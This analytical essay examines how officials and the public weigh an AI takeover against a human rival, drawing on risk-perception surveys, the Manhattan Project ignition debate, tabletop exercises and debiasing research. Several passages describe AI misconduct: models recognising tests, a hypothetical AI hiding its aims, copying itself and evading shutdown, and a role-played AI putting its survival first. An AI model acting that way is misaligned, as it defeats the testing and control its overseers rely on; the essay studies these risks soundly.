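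### What Americans want their government to prevent

Officials who find war easier to recall than an AI takeover may be remembering history accurately, since there have been many wars and no AI takeovers. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman (2019) found that Americans have a good sense of which dangers kill more people.

Friedman surveyed 3,000 American adults about 100 risks, including all 69 that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015. Each respondent made 60 comparisons between two randomly chosen risks, picking the one they thought, for example, killed more Americans last year or deserved more federal spending. Because respondents had to choose, they couldn't call everything a top priority. A risk's score on each question was the share of its comparisons in which respondents picked it.

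Respondents got 72% of the comparisons about deaths right, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths was 0.82. But their spending priorities depended much more on how unfair they judged a risk to be to its victims (regression coefficient 0.41) and how responsible they judged the government to be for reducing it (0.34) than on harm, whose coefficient of 0.11 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Harm alone explained about a third of the variation in priorities, while all three factors together explained 83%.

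The table gives the rank of some of the risks out of 100, where 1 is the highest.

| Risk | Spending priority | Deaths last year | Unfairness to victims | Government responsibility | Harm in a disastrous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 3 | 51 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 98 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Warfare | 24 | 52 | 19 | 7 | 29 |
| Climate change | 38 | 89 | 78 | 28 | 61 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 96 | 93 | 69 | 97 |
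| Bicycle accidents | 96 | 54 | 92 | 93 | 88 |

People who wanted to spend heavily on preventing terrorism mostly knew that it killed relatively few Americans. They thought its victims especially deserved protection, and statistics can't correct that view because it is a value judgment. This seriously undermines the assumption that people give human enemies high priority because they misjudge the odds.

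Probability neglect doesn't explain the low priority for AI as well. Respondents ranked AI below bicycle accidents for the harm it could do in a disastrous year. This is a belief about the size of the danger, and it could be wrong. They answered years before today's AI systems existed, so their ranking is weak evidence of current opinion.

Friedman's data are correlational, and he acknowledges that people may call a risk unfair to justify a policy they already support. His respondents also compared deaths in the past year, which does not test whether they can judge a disaster that has never happened. Likelihood mattered more in a smaller study, *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, which surveyed 122 members of a professional society for risk analysis and 150 other people about various risks. Their desire for action depended largely on worry, which depended largely on how probable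 they thought the harm was.

### Emotion as a judgment of value

In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan (2008) defends the role of feeling in these judgments. He follows Martha Nussbaum in treating emotions as judgments of value, whereas Sunstein treats emotion as a shortcut that people use in place of calculation and that often misleads them. Anger, for example, is an accurate response to an insult for people who value their honor. People whose brain damage has cut them off from their emotions have trouble recognizing threats to what they care about, and little motivation to respond.

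This suggests another explanation of probability neglect. When people decide whether to tolerate a risk, they may care more about what the decision expresses than about how many lives it saves. In one survey, 87% of those who opposed more gun control agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection, even if gun control greatly reduced crime. People who hold that view have no reason to change their minds when they see a new estimate of the number of deaths.

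Kahan similarly argues that people's values determine which part of a vivid event alarms them. After a school shooting, some people picture the dead children and become more worried about guns. Others picture teachers who could have stopped the killer if the law had let them carry weapons, and become more worried about gun control.

Kahan and his colleagues tested the two accounts with nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. About 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about it, yet nearly 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. If people use emotion in place of knowledge, emotion should have less influence on those who know more. Instead, it had more influence on them, and more on participants who received information before giving their opinion. Kahan says the study is "definitely not" conclusive. The result could also mean that informed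 people are better at finding reasons for what they already feel.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues began the argument in *Fear of Democracy*, objecting that expert cost-benefit analysis detaches the law from ordinary people's idea of a good society. Sunstein (2006) replied in *Misfearing* that cultural differences in fear result from people's limited ability to process information. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a commitment to democracy forbids dismissing popular fears on that ground. *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions* (2008), a response to the debate, judged that Kahan had successfully challenged Sunstein's view of emotion as bias.

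Citizens of the state in the opening example may consider conquest by a hated neighbor worse than its death toll suggests, and the size of the loss should reflect that. If defeat counts as a loss of *D*, refusing the AI has an expected loss of 0.40*D*, and accepting it has an expected loss of 0.10*D* + 50. Accepting is better once *D* is above about 167, so citizens who consider defeat more than two-thirds worse than the original 100 could reasonably accept.

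But they would have to apply the same value to both dangers, because an AI takeover would also subject them to a power they never chose. If their hatred of subjugation makes both dangers count for two-thirds more, refusing is still better. Their values also don't make a misaligned system more likely to obey.

### New dangers and familiar enemies

A technology that has never caused a catastrophe may be safe, or it may not have been used often enough for one to happen. Suppose that ten states have each deployed a powerful AI system and none has lost control of it. If each deployment carried a 5% chance of takeover, there would still be about a 60% chance that all ten went well (0.95^10). Someone who initially thought a 5% risk and no risk were equally likely should now put the chance of the 5% risk at 0.60 / (0.60 + 1), or about 37%. Ten successes would lower that chance only from 50% to 37%,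 and the first state to deploy such a system has no earlier deployments to go by.

Wiener made a similar point about catastrophes that give no chance to learn from experience. The physicist Percy Bridgman had raised it about nuclear weapons in 1946. He feared that an underwater test might set off a fusion reaction in the sea, and warned that even the best minds could not imagine everything that might happen under conditions no one had experienced. The test went ahead without causing such a reaction, but Bridgman's warning was still reasonable because physicists could dismiss his fear only by studying it.

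An enemy's long record doesn't guarantee that people will estimate its danger accurately. Surveys by Lerner's group showed that Americans greatly overestimated the risk from terrorists after September 11. Governments can also overestimate an enemy, and one such error helped produce the atomic bomb.

### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb faced a visible rival, Nazi Germany, and a danger without precedent. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and some of the world's best physicists still worked in Germany. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The physicist Leo Szilard, who helped write the letter, also urged colleagues to keep their fission research secret. The fear of a German bomb was therefore well founded,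 although nobody knew how far the Germans had got.

The unprecedented danger was that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Edward Teller reportedly did calculations suggesting that the bomb's heat could trigger runaway fusion in the air. Teller raised this worry with Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, and with other physicists.

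They could check it with known physics. For the fire to spread, nitrogen nuclei in the air would have to fuse and heat the air around them enough to keep the reaction going. But electrons in very hot air give off radiation, which carries energy away. The fire dies out if the air loses energy this way faster than fusion supplies it.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three Manhattan Project scientists concluded that energy losses "always overcompensate the gains". They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen reacts far more readily than anyone expected. Under that assumption, the losses were less than three times the gains at the most extreme temperatures they considered. Reaching those temperatures would have taken a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic meters, and another form of energy loss would then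 have stopped the reaction.

The report is dated a year after the first nuclear test, so the wartime calculations may have differed in detail. It also ends with a call for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979, other physicists concluded that no bomb could set fire to the Earth's air or oceans. The oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and even then it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb to ignite them.

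According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity, and would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition were more than about three in a million. The 1946 report gives no such probability, and historians have only Buck's later account for it. We can still apply this limit to the opening example, where the AI reduces the expected loss from defeat by 30 units. A three-in-a-million chance of catastrophe outweighs that reduction only if the catastrophe counts as more than 30 / 0.000003, or 10 million units, which is 100,000 times as bad as defeat.

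The fear of a German bomb was greatly exaggerated. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near having one. In 1942, their army had given up hope of getting a bomb in time for the war, and their scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had done in December 1942. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works on the subject, notes that spies for the Soviet Union, then an American ally, were meanwhile undermining the secrecy of the American bomb project.

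Overestimating Germany in 1942 was not necessarily a bias, because a careful government with so little information and so much at stake might have made the same choice. The project's continuation after Strasbourg is more revealing. The original reason for it had gone, but almost nobody left, and the first bomb exploded two months after Germany surrendered. By then the United States had other reasons to continue, above all the war with Japan. Those reasons may have been good, but people rarely drop a project just because its first justification has failed.

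The ignition story counts against the hypothesis, because the rival did not stop the physicists from examining an unprecedented danger. That danger was also very vivid. James Conant, another leader of the project, was so stunned by the first flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Yet the project went ahead because the physicists trusted their calculation.

No similar calculation exists for misalignment. Physicists knew which reactions could spread the fire through nitrogen, and they could overestimate each one to get an upper limit. Nobody knows how to list everything a trained AI system might come to pursue. An AI model can also detect that it is being tested, which may make the results less reliable.

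Even a good calculation might be wrong. Suppose the physicists were 99.9% sure of theirs and without it would have put the chance of ignition at 1%. The remaining risk would be 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million, which is above the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. There is no such calculation for AI, so the estimate depends entirely on judgments on which experts disagree widely.

Hatz lists other differences from nuclear weapons, including that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the research, and digital systems are harder to detect than bombs. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. In a work Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord draws a warning from the Soviet spying. If secrets leak as quickly as they did then, rivals will stay close behind the leader, who will have little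 time for safety work at the end. A government that waits until it is safely ahead to examine its AI properly may therefore never be able to do so.

### Three tests

Changing one feature of the problem at a time can show whether someone gives the rival more weight out of bias or sound judgment, which the choice alone can't show. These tests work equally well on people alarmed about AI and people alarmed about a rival.

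**Change the probability.** It isn't enough to check whether someone switches sides when the odds change, because a person with strong values may have good reason to choose the same option at 1% and at 10%. A better question is what chance of takeover they would accept in return for the AI's help. If defeat counts as *D*, takeover counts as *T*, and the chance of defeat is *d* without the AI and 10% with it, the highest acceptable chance of takeover is

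p = (d − 0.10) × D / T

When *d* falls from 40% to 20%, *p* should fall by two-thirds, whatever values people give *D* and *T*. In the opening example, it falls from 3% to 1%. Especially cautious people may not follow the formula exactly, but someone whose answer hardly changes is neglecting the probability of defeat.

The same question can expose probability neglect in someone who fears AI. A person who would refuse the system at any chance of takeover above zero is treating *T* as infinite. They should be equally unwilling to accept a tiny chance of extinction from a nuclear war that the AI might have prevented. If they accept that chance without a thought, something other than the prospect of extinction is behind their refusal. But refusing at low odds is consistent if *T* is very large and finite. At Compton's supposed limit of three in a million, even a 0.01% chance of takeover would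 be over 30 times too high.

Kahan's objection applies here, because some people act on principle. An officer might refuse to put weapons under any machine's control, whatever the odds. Researchers could distinguish a principle from a bias by asking the officer to state the rule in advance and then show what would be lost by following it, since people who hold a principle usually accept that it has drawbacks.

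One way to test whether vividness is affecting a decision is to make the description less vivid. One group of officials could see photographs of the rival's last attack, and another could read a table with the same casualties. For AI, one group could read a story about machines seizing a city, and another a dry account of the same events. If the groups choose differently, the presentation affected the decision. This doesn't show which group was right, since a dull table can make people worry too little.

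The two versions must also contain the same facts, which is hard to ensure. In Sunstein's arsenic experiment, students who read the emotional description learned that the cancer was intensely painful, and it is not a mistake to pay more to avoid a more painful disease.

One test is to change only the culprit. Two groups of officials could consider a 5% chance that a month-long power failure kills 10,000 people. One group would learn that an enemy attack would cause the failure, and the other that the government's own misaligned AI would. If the first group would spend twice as much on prevention as the second, the culprit's identity is affecting its judgment.

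There are good reasons why it might. A strong defense can deter an enemy from trying again, and a flaw in an AI system may exist in thousands of copies, so the researchers would have to specify that no further harm follows in either case. Any remaining difference could still reflect a value, because Friedman's respondents often called a risk unfair when someone inflicted it deliberately. But spending twice as much to prevent the attack implies that 5,000 deaths at the enemy's hands are as bad as 10,000 caused by the AI. Officials who would defend that ratio in public are making a moral judgment, but if it embarrasses them, the difference is probably a bias.

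People alarmed about AI could imagine a group of human conspirators, instead of a machine, taking permanent control of the world and killing the same number of people. Some might still fear the machine more, because they think human rulers would at least preserve something of human culture. Others might realize that they had hardly thought about the conspirators. The Harvard audience's average estimate of 50.5% can't show which of these reactions its members would have had.

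## What helps people weigh the two dangers more accurately?

Officials in the worked example could wrongly accept the AI because they put the chance of takeover at 2% instead of 5%, or because they believed the 5% figure but gave it too little weight. Better evidence can correct a mistaken estimate, but it doesn't help officials who already have the right figure and underweight it. Those officials need something that draws their attention to the danger, though that may lead them to exaggerate it.

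### Numbers instead of words

In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success", but he did not say how likely success was. Security officials often avoid numerical probabilities, partly because they fear that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and leaders too ready to act on it.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and on 3,017 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants considered military proposals such as a raid to free three aid workers from ISIS. Some read the probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others read percentages. Participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information,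 each on a seven-point scale.

Participants were generally no more eager to act when given numbers instead of words. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The online participants were also less willing to act when given numbers. But among the other 208 officials, average support across three proposals was only 0.10 lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

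Friedman and colleagues could not tell whether participants thought harder about the risks or just disliked basing decisions on numbers. Another possible explanation is that readers can multiply percentages, but few would guess that "likely" and "very likely" can combine to roughly even odds. In one version of the raid, analysts considered it "likely" that the hostages were at the suspected compound, and "very likely" that soldiers could free them if they were. Those terms stood for 65% and 80%, so the chance of a rescue was 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%.

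Words could also hide a disagreement that matters to the state in the opening example. On the seven-word scale in these experiments, "remote" covers 0% to 14%, so the superforecasters' 2% and the experts' 12% would get the same label, although they call for opposite decisions. Agencies that insist on words can choose better ones, though even these cover a range of probabilities. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people understood evidence-based vocabularies better than the ones American and British intelligence used.

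Officials were less accurate when they had to produce numbers themselves. In a second experiment, participants estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages gave more extreme answers, on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who answered in words. Their Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between an estimate and the truth, were 14% worse. Without the least accurate quarter of officials, the difference fell to 5%, and Friedman and colleagues think training could reduce it further.

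A clear number may still not change a frightened person's mind. In the experiments on electric shocks and side effects, people knew the exact odds and often gave them little weight. Nobody in the hostage experiment was in danger, so its results may not apply to a government that expects to lose a war.

### Two minutes of training

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

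Before taking a survey, some randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read it. Lower scores are better, so the training worked, but even the trained officials did worse on average than if they had answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.250. Each official took only one survey, so the improvement may not last.

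This kind of training could do harm if officials applied it mechanically to AI. Friedman advises them to treat outcomes they consider unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%. That suits the survey, in which statements that officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. In the opening example, the advice would raise the estimated chance of takeover from 5% to about 40% and leave the chance of defeat at 40%. But the survey used statements chosen to be plausibly true or false, and there is no reason to assume that an AI takeover is like a typical survey statement.

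### Both dangers on one page

Officials also tend to overestimate whatever possibility they are considering. Friedman asked some of them to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, another jihadist group, since 2010, and asked others to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two averages should add up to no more than 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. Friedman suggests that people may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

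Friedman recommends assessing several possibilities together. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. The analysts might have avoided the mistake if they had asked from the start what the tubes might be for and given each use a probability.

A government could do the same with the rival and the AI by describing them in the same format before anyone recommends an action. For the opening example, the page might look like this:

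| | Defeat by the rival | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if the state refuses the AI | 40% | 0% |
| Chance if the state accepts the AI | 10% | 5% |
| Harm | 100 | 1,000 |
| Evidence | Past attacks, satellite photographs | Engineers' suspicions, tests the AI may have recognized |
| Reversibility | The state might regain its independence | Possibly permanent |

Each adviser would fill in the page alone, giving a range and a reason for every probability. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, recommend recording judgments before hearing what others think, because people tend to follow the group. They also suggest giving policymakers the same options in different orders, since people remember the first and last items best. Half the advisers could start with the rival and half with the AI. They would compare their pages before discussing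 what to do.

The evidence supports only parts of this procedure. In the dictionary experiment, people made more use of an unfamiliar number when they could compare options, but they were not judging something they feared. A shared format can also make a guess about AI look as reliable as a count of enemy tanks, which is why the page needs a row for evidence. Officials who have already made up their minds can still choose figures that support their view.

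Reversibility should have its own row because it affects the value of waiting. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be sound, with no chance of takeover, or flawed, with a 10% chance, and a month of testing would reveal which. The state would then accept a sound AI, with an expected loss of 10, or refuse a flawed one, with an expected loss of 40. The average is 25, compared with 40 for refusing at once, so the test is worth the delay unless waiting raises the chance of defeat by 15 percentage points or more. A state that accepts immediately and can't withdraw gives up this benefit.

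A test is useful only if it catches enough of the flawed systems. If it misses half of them, an AI that passes still has a one-third chance of being flawed, and the chance of takeover is 3.3%. That is above the 3% threshold, so the state should refuse whatever the result. This is a realistic problem because some AI models can recognize when they are being tested.

### Exercises and role-playing

Unlike a table of probabilities, a crisis exercise gives officials an experience they can later recall, which could make an unprecedented danger easier to picture.

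*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to launch cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the company that made FlowGPT. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and was harder to monitor.

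Officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis, and afterwards wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model, so they relied on its developer. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a failure and turning against a strategic asset. The state in the opening example could face the same difficulty if it depended on its AI before finding a serious fault in it.

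But the danger in these exercises came from human criminals, not misalignment. Shamir and colleagues report the priorities officials raised, but they give no before-and-after measurement and no comparison with officials who had not taken part. The "Robot Insurgency" exercise did involve misaligned AI, but Smith and colleagues saw players turn their attention to it only after the organizers had told them who was responsible.

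RAND has run 52 sessions of this kind, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. He describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion effort to build AGI within a year, while an American company says it already has AGI and asks for government support. Researchers could use this scenario to measure how taking part changes players' estimates of the chances of losing to China and of losing control of the AI. They would ask a randomly chosen half of the players for these estimates before the exercise and the other half afterwards.

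For now, much of the case for role-playing rests on testimony. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, took part in a simulation based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. A dozen people participated, in roles that included a US president and a chief of staff, and each half-hour round represented a few months. Adler played the AI. A dice roll determined its values, making it willing to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

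Adler says that playing a misaligned AI gave him an interesting perspective on what it is like to try to succeed as one. But he already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so we can't tell from his account whether the game would change a skeptic's mind. He also points out that his plans were probably worse than those of a real superintelligence. A human player gives the AI a face and a human way of thinking, so officials who play against one might learn to look for a schemer and still miss a gradual loss of control.

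### Before and after a talk at Harvard

At the Harvard event on March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event.

Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from broad ranges, though, so the median could only move in large steps. Most people gave the same answer both times. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

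| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers and the experts began with similar estimates and ended further apart. If the newcomers had only been learning what the experts already knew, their estimates should not have moved away from the experts' estimates. The evidence is weak because there were only ten experts, two of whom changed their answers, and the experts could also be wrong. But it suggests that a persuasive talk may raise estimates without making them more accurate.

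The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and those who raised their estimates the most tended to gain confidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* treats this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. Friedman's data give reason for more caution, since the officials who were most certain tended to be the least accurate.

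The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. The survey did not ask about a human rival, so even if the talk increased attention to AI, the results don't show whether it changed how the audience would weigh the two dangers.

### Messages about AI risk

Unlike the Harvard survey, Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines, published in 2025, had a control group. But the headlines changed people's ratings only slightly, and the researchers did not ask participants to choose between AI and an enemy.

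Longer readings may do little for people who already know the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that gave AI experts articles on AI safety. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to establish an effect.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal 2024 survey that compared several arguments for AI risk with a control argument. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates of AI risk the most. Arguments about dangerous new AI agents did less well, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. This fits the idea that people find a new danger easier to imagine when it resembles something they know. However, a reader's comment on AI Impacts points out that adding counterarguments reversed the direction of the effects.

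In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious recorded how conservative and liberal focus groups reacted as they listened to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, before turning to future catastrophes. That order may win support for safety rules, but the tests were not randomized, and they measured approval rather than how accurately people weighed the dangers.

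A message that corrects a bias should make people respond to the odds, not just worry more. To test this, researchers could tell half the audience that the chance of an AI takeover is 1% and the other half that it is 10%. If both halves would give up the same amount of protection from the human rival to avoid a takeover, the message has made indifferent people afraid without making them take the probability into account.

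### When a story is too convincing

Exercises and talks often rely on detailed stories, and detail can make an event seem more likely when it should seem less likely, as it did for the analysts who considered a Soviet invasion of Poland. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. In the classic experiment, participants read a description of a woman named Linda that made her sound like a feminist rather than a bank teller. When they ranked statements by probability, 85% put "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Roy-Stang and Davies cite a replication in which 58% made the mistake.

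Stories about AI catastrophe usually have several steps. In one such story, a company builds a superhuman system, the system hides its aims, the government connects it to military networks, it copies itself elsewhere, and nobody can shut it down. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.7^5, or about 17%. An audience that finds every step believable may still think the ending is likely.

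The same error can shift attention back to the rival. Roy-Stang and Davies warn that people may think it more likely that a particular company will build AGI than that anyone will. Officials could similarly judge "a Chinese AI escapes human control" more likely than "an AI escapes human control" because the first statement involves a familiar rival. They might then guard only against Chinese systems.

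People also make the opposite mistake when an event can happen in many ways. In one experiment, they could bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Most bets went to the first option, which had a 48% chance of winning, although the second had a 52% chance.

Loss of control could likewise happen in many ways. If there were 20 independent routes to it, each with a chance of 0.25%, the total would be about 5%. An exercise that acts out one route might make it seem ten times as likely as it is, at 2.5%, and make players forget the other 19. They would overestimate that route and still underestimate the total danger. A rival can also attack in many ways, so a fair comparison has to list the routes to both dangers.

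Incentives and discussion seem to help. In the replication that Roy-Stang and Davies cite, small rewards for the right answer cut the error rate from 58% to 33%. The rate was 34% among participants who could consult one other person and 17% among those who could consult two. Officials could work alone to estimate the probability of each step in a story, then check the overall estimate in groups of three.

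### Advice from research on bias

Roy-Stang and Davies review existing research on more than 20 biases that could affect decisions about AI. They did not test their suggested remedies on such decisions, so their advice is best read as ideas to try.

Roy-Stang and Davies recommend estimating the size of each harm explicitly, which suits this choice well. People in one study would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and only $88 to save 200,000, which shows how weakly they can respond to the size of a harm. If officials felt that a takeover was only 10% worse than defeat, they would count it as 110 instead of 1,000. The expected loss from accepting the AI would then seem to be 10 + 5.5 = 15.5, and they would wrongly accept, a mistake that explicit estimates would expose.

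Other remedies work only for events that happen often. One is to graph how often similar events have happened, but there are no past AI takeovers to graph. Rewarding accurate forecasts has a similar problem, because a forecaster who correctly predicts a takeover may not be able to collect the reward afterward. Rewards could still improve forecasts of smaller failures that officials would see within a year.

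Roy-Stang and Davies advise managers to ask for reports that contain only the key variables, so that irrelevant information doesn't distort their judgment. This could backfire, because somebody has to decide what is irrelevant. In a ministry preparing for war, that person might cut the engineers' doubts about the AI first.

Their list also doesn't show officials which way to correct themselves, since the availability heuristic could make people worry too much or too little about AI. The paper covers several errors in judging probability but has no section on probability neglect. An official could follow all its forecasting advice, arrive at an accurate estimate of 5%, and still ignore that estimate when making a decision.
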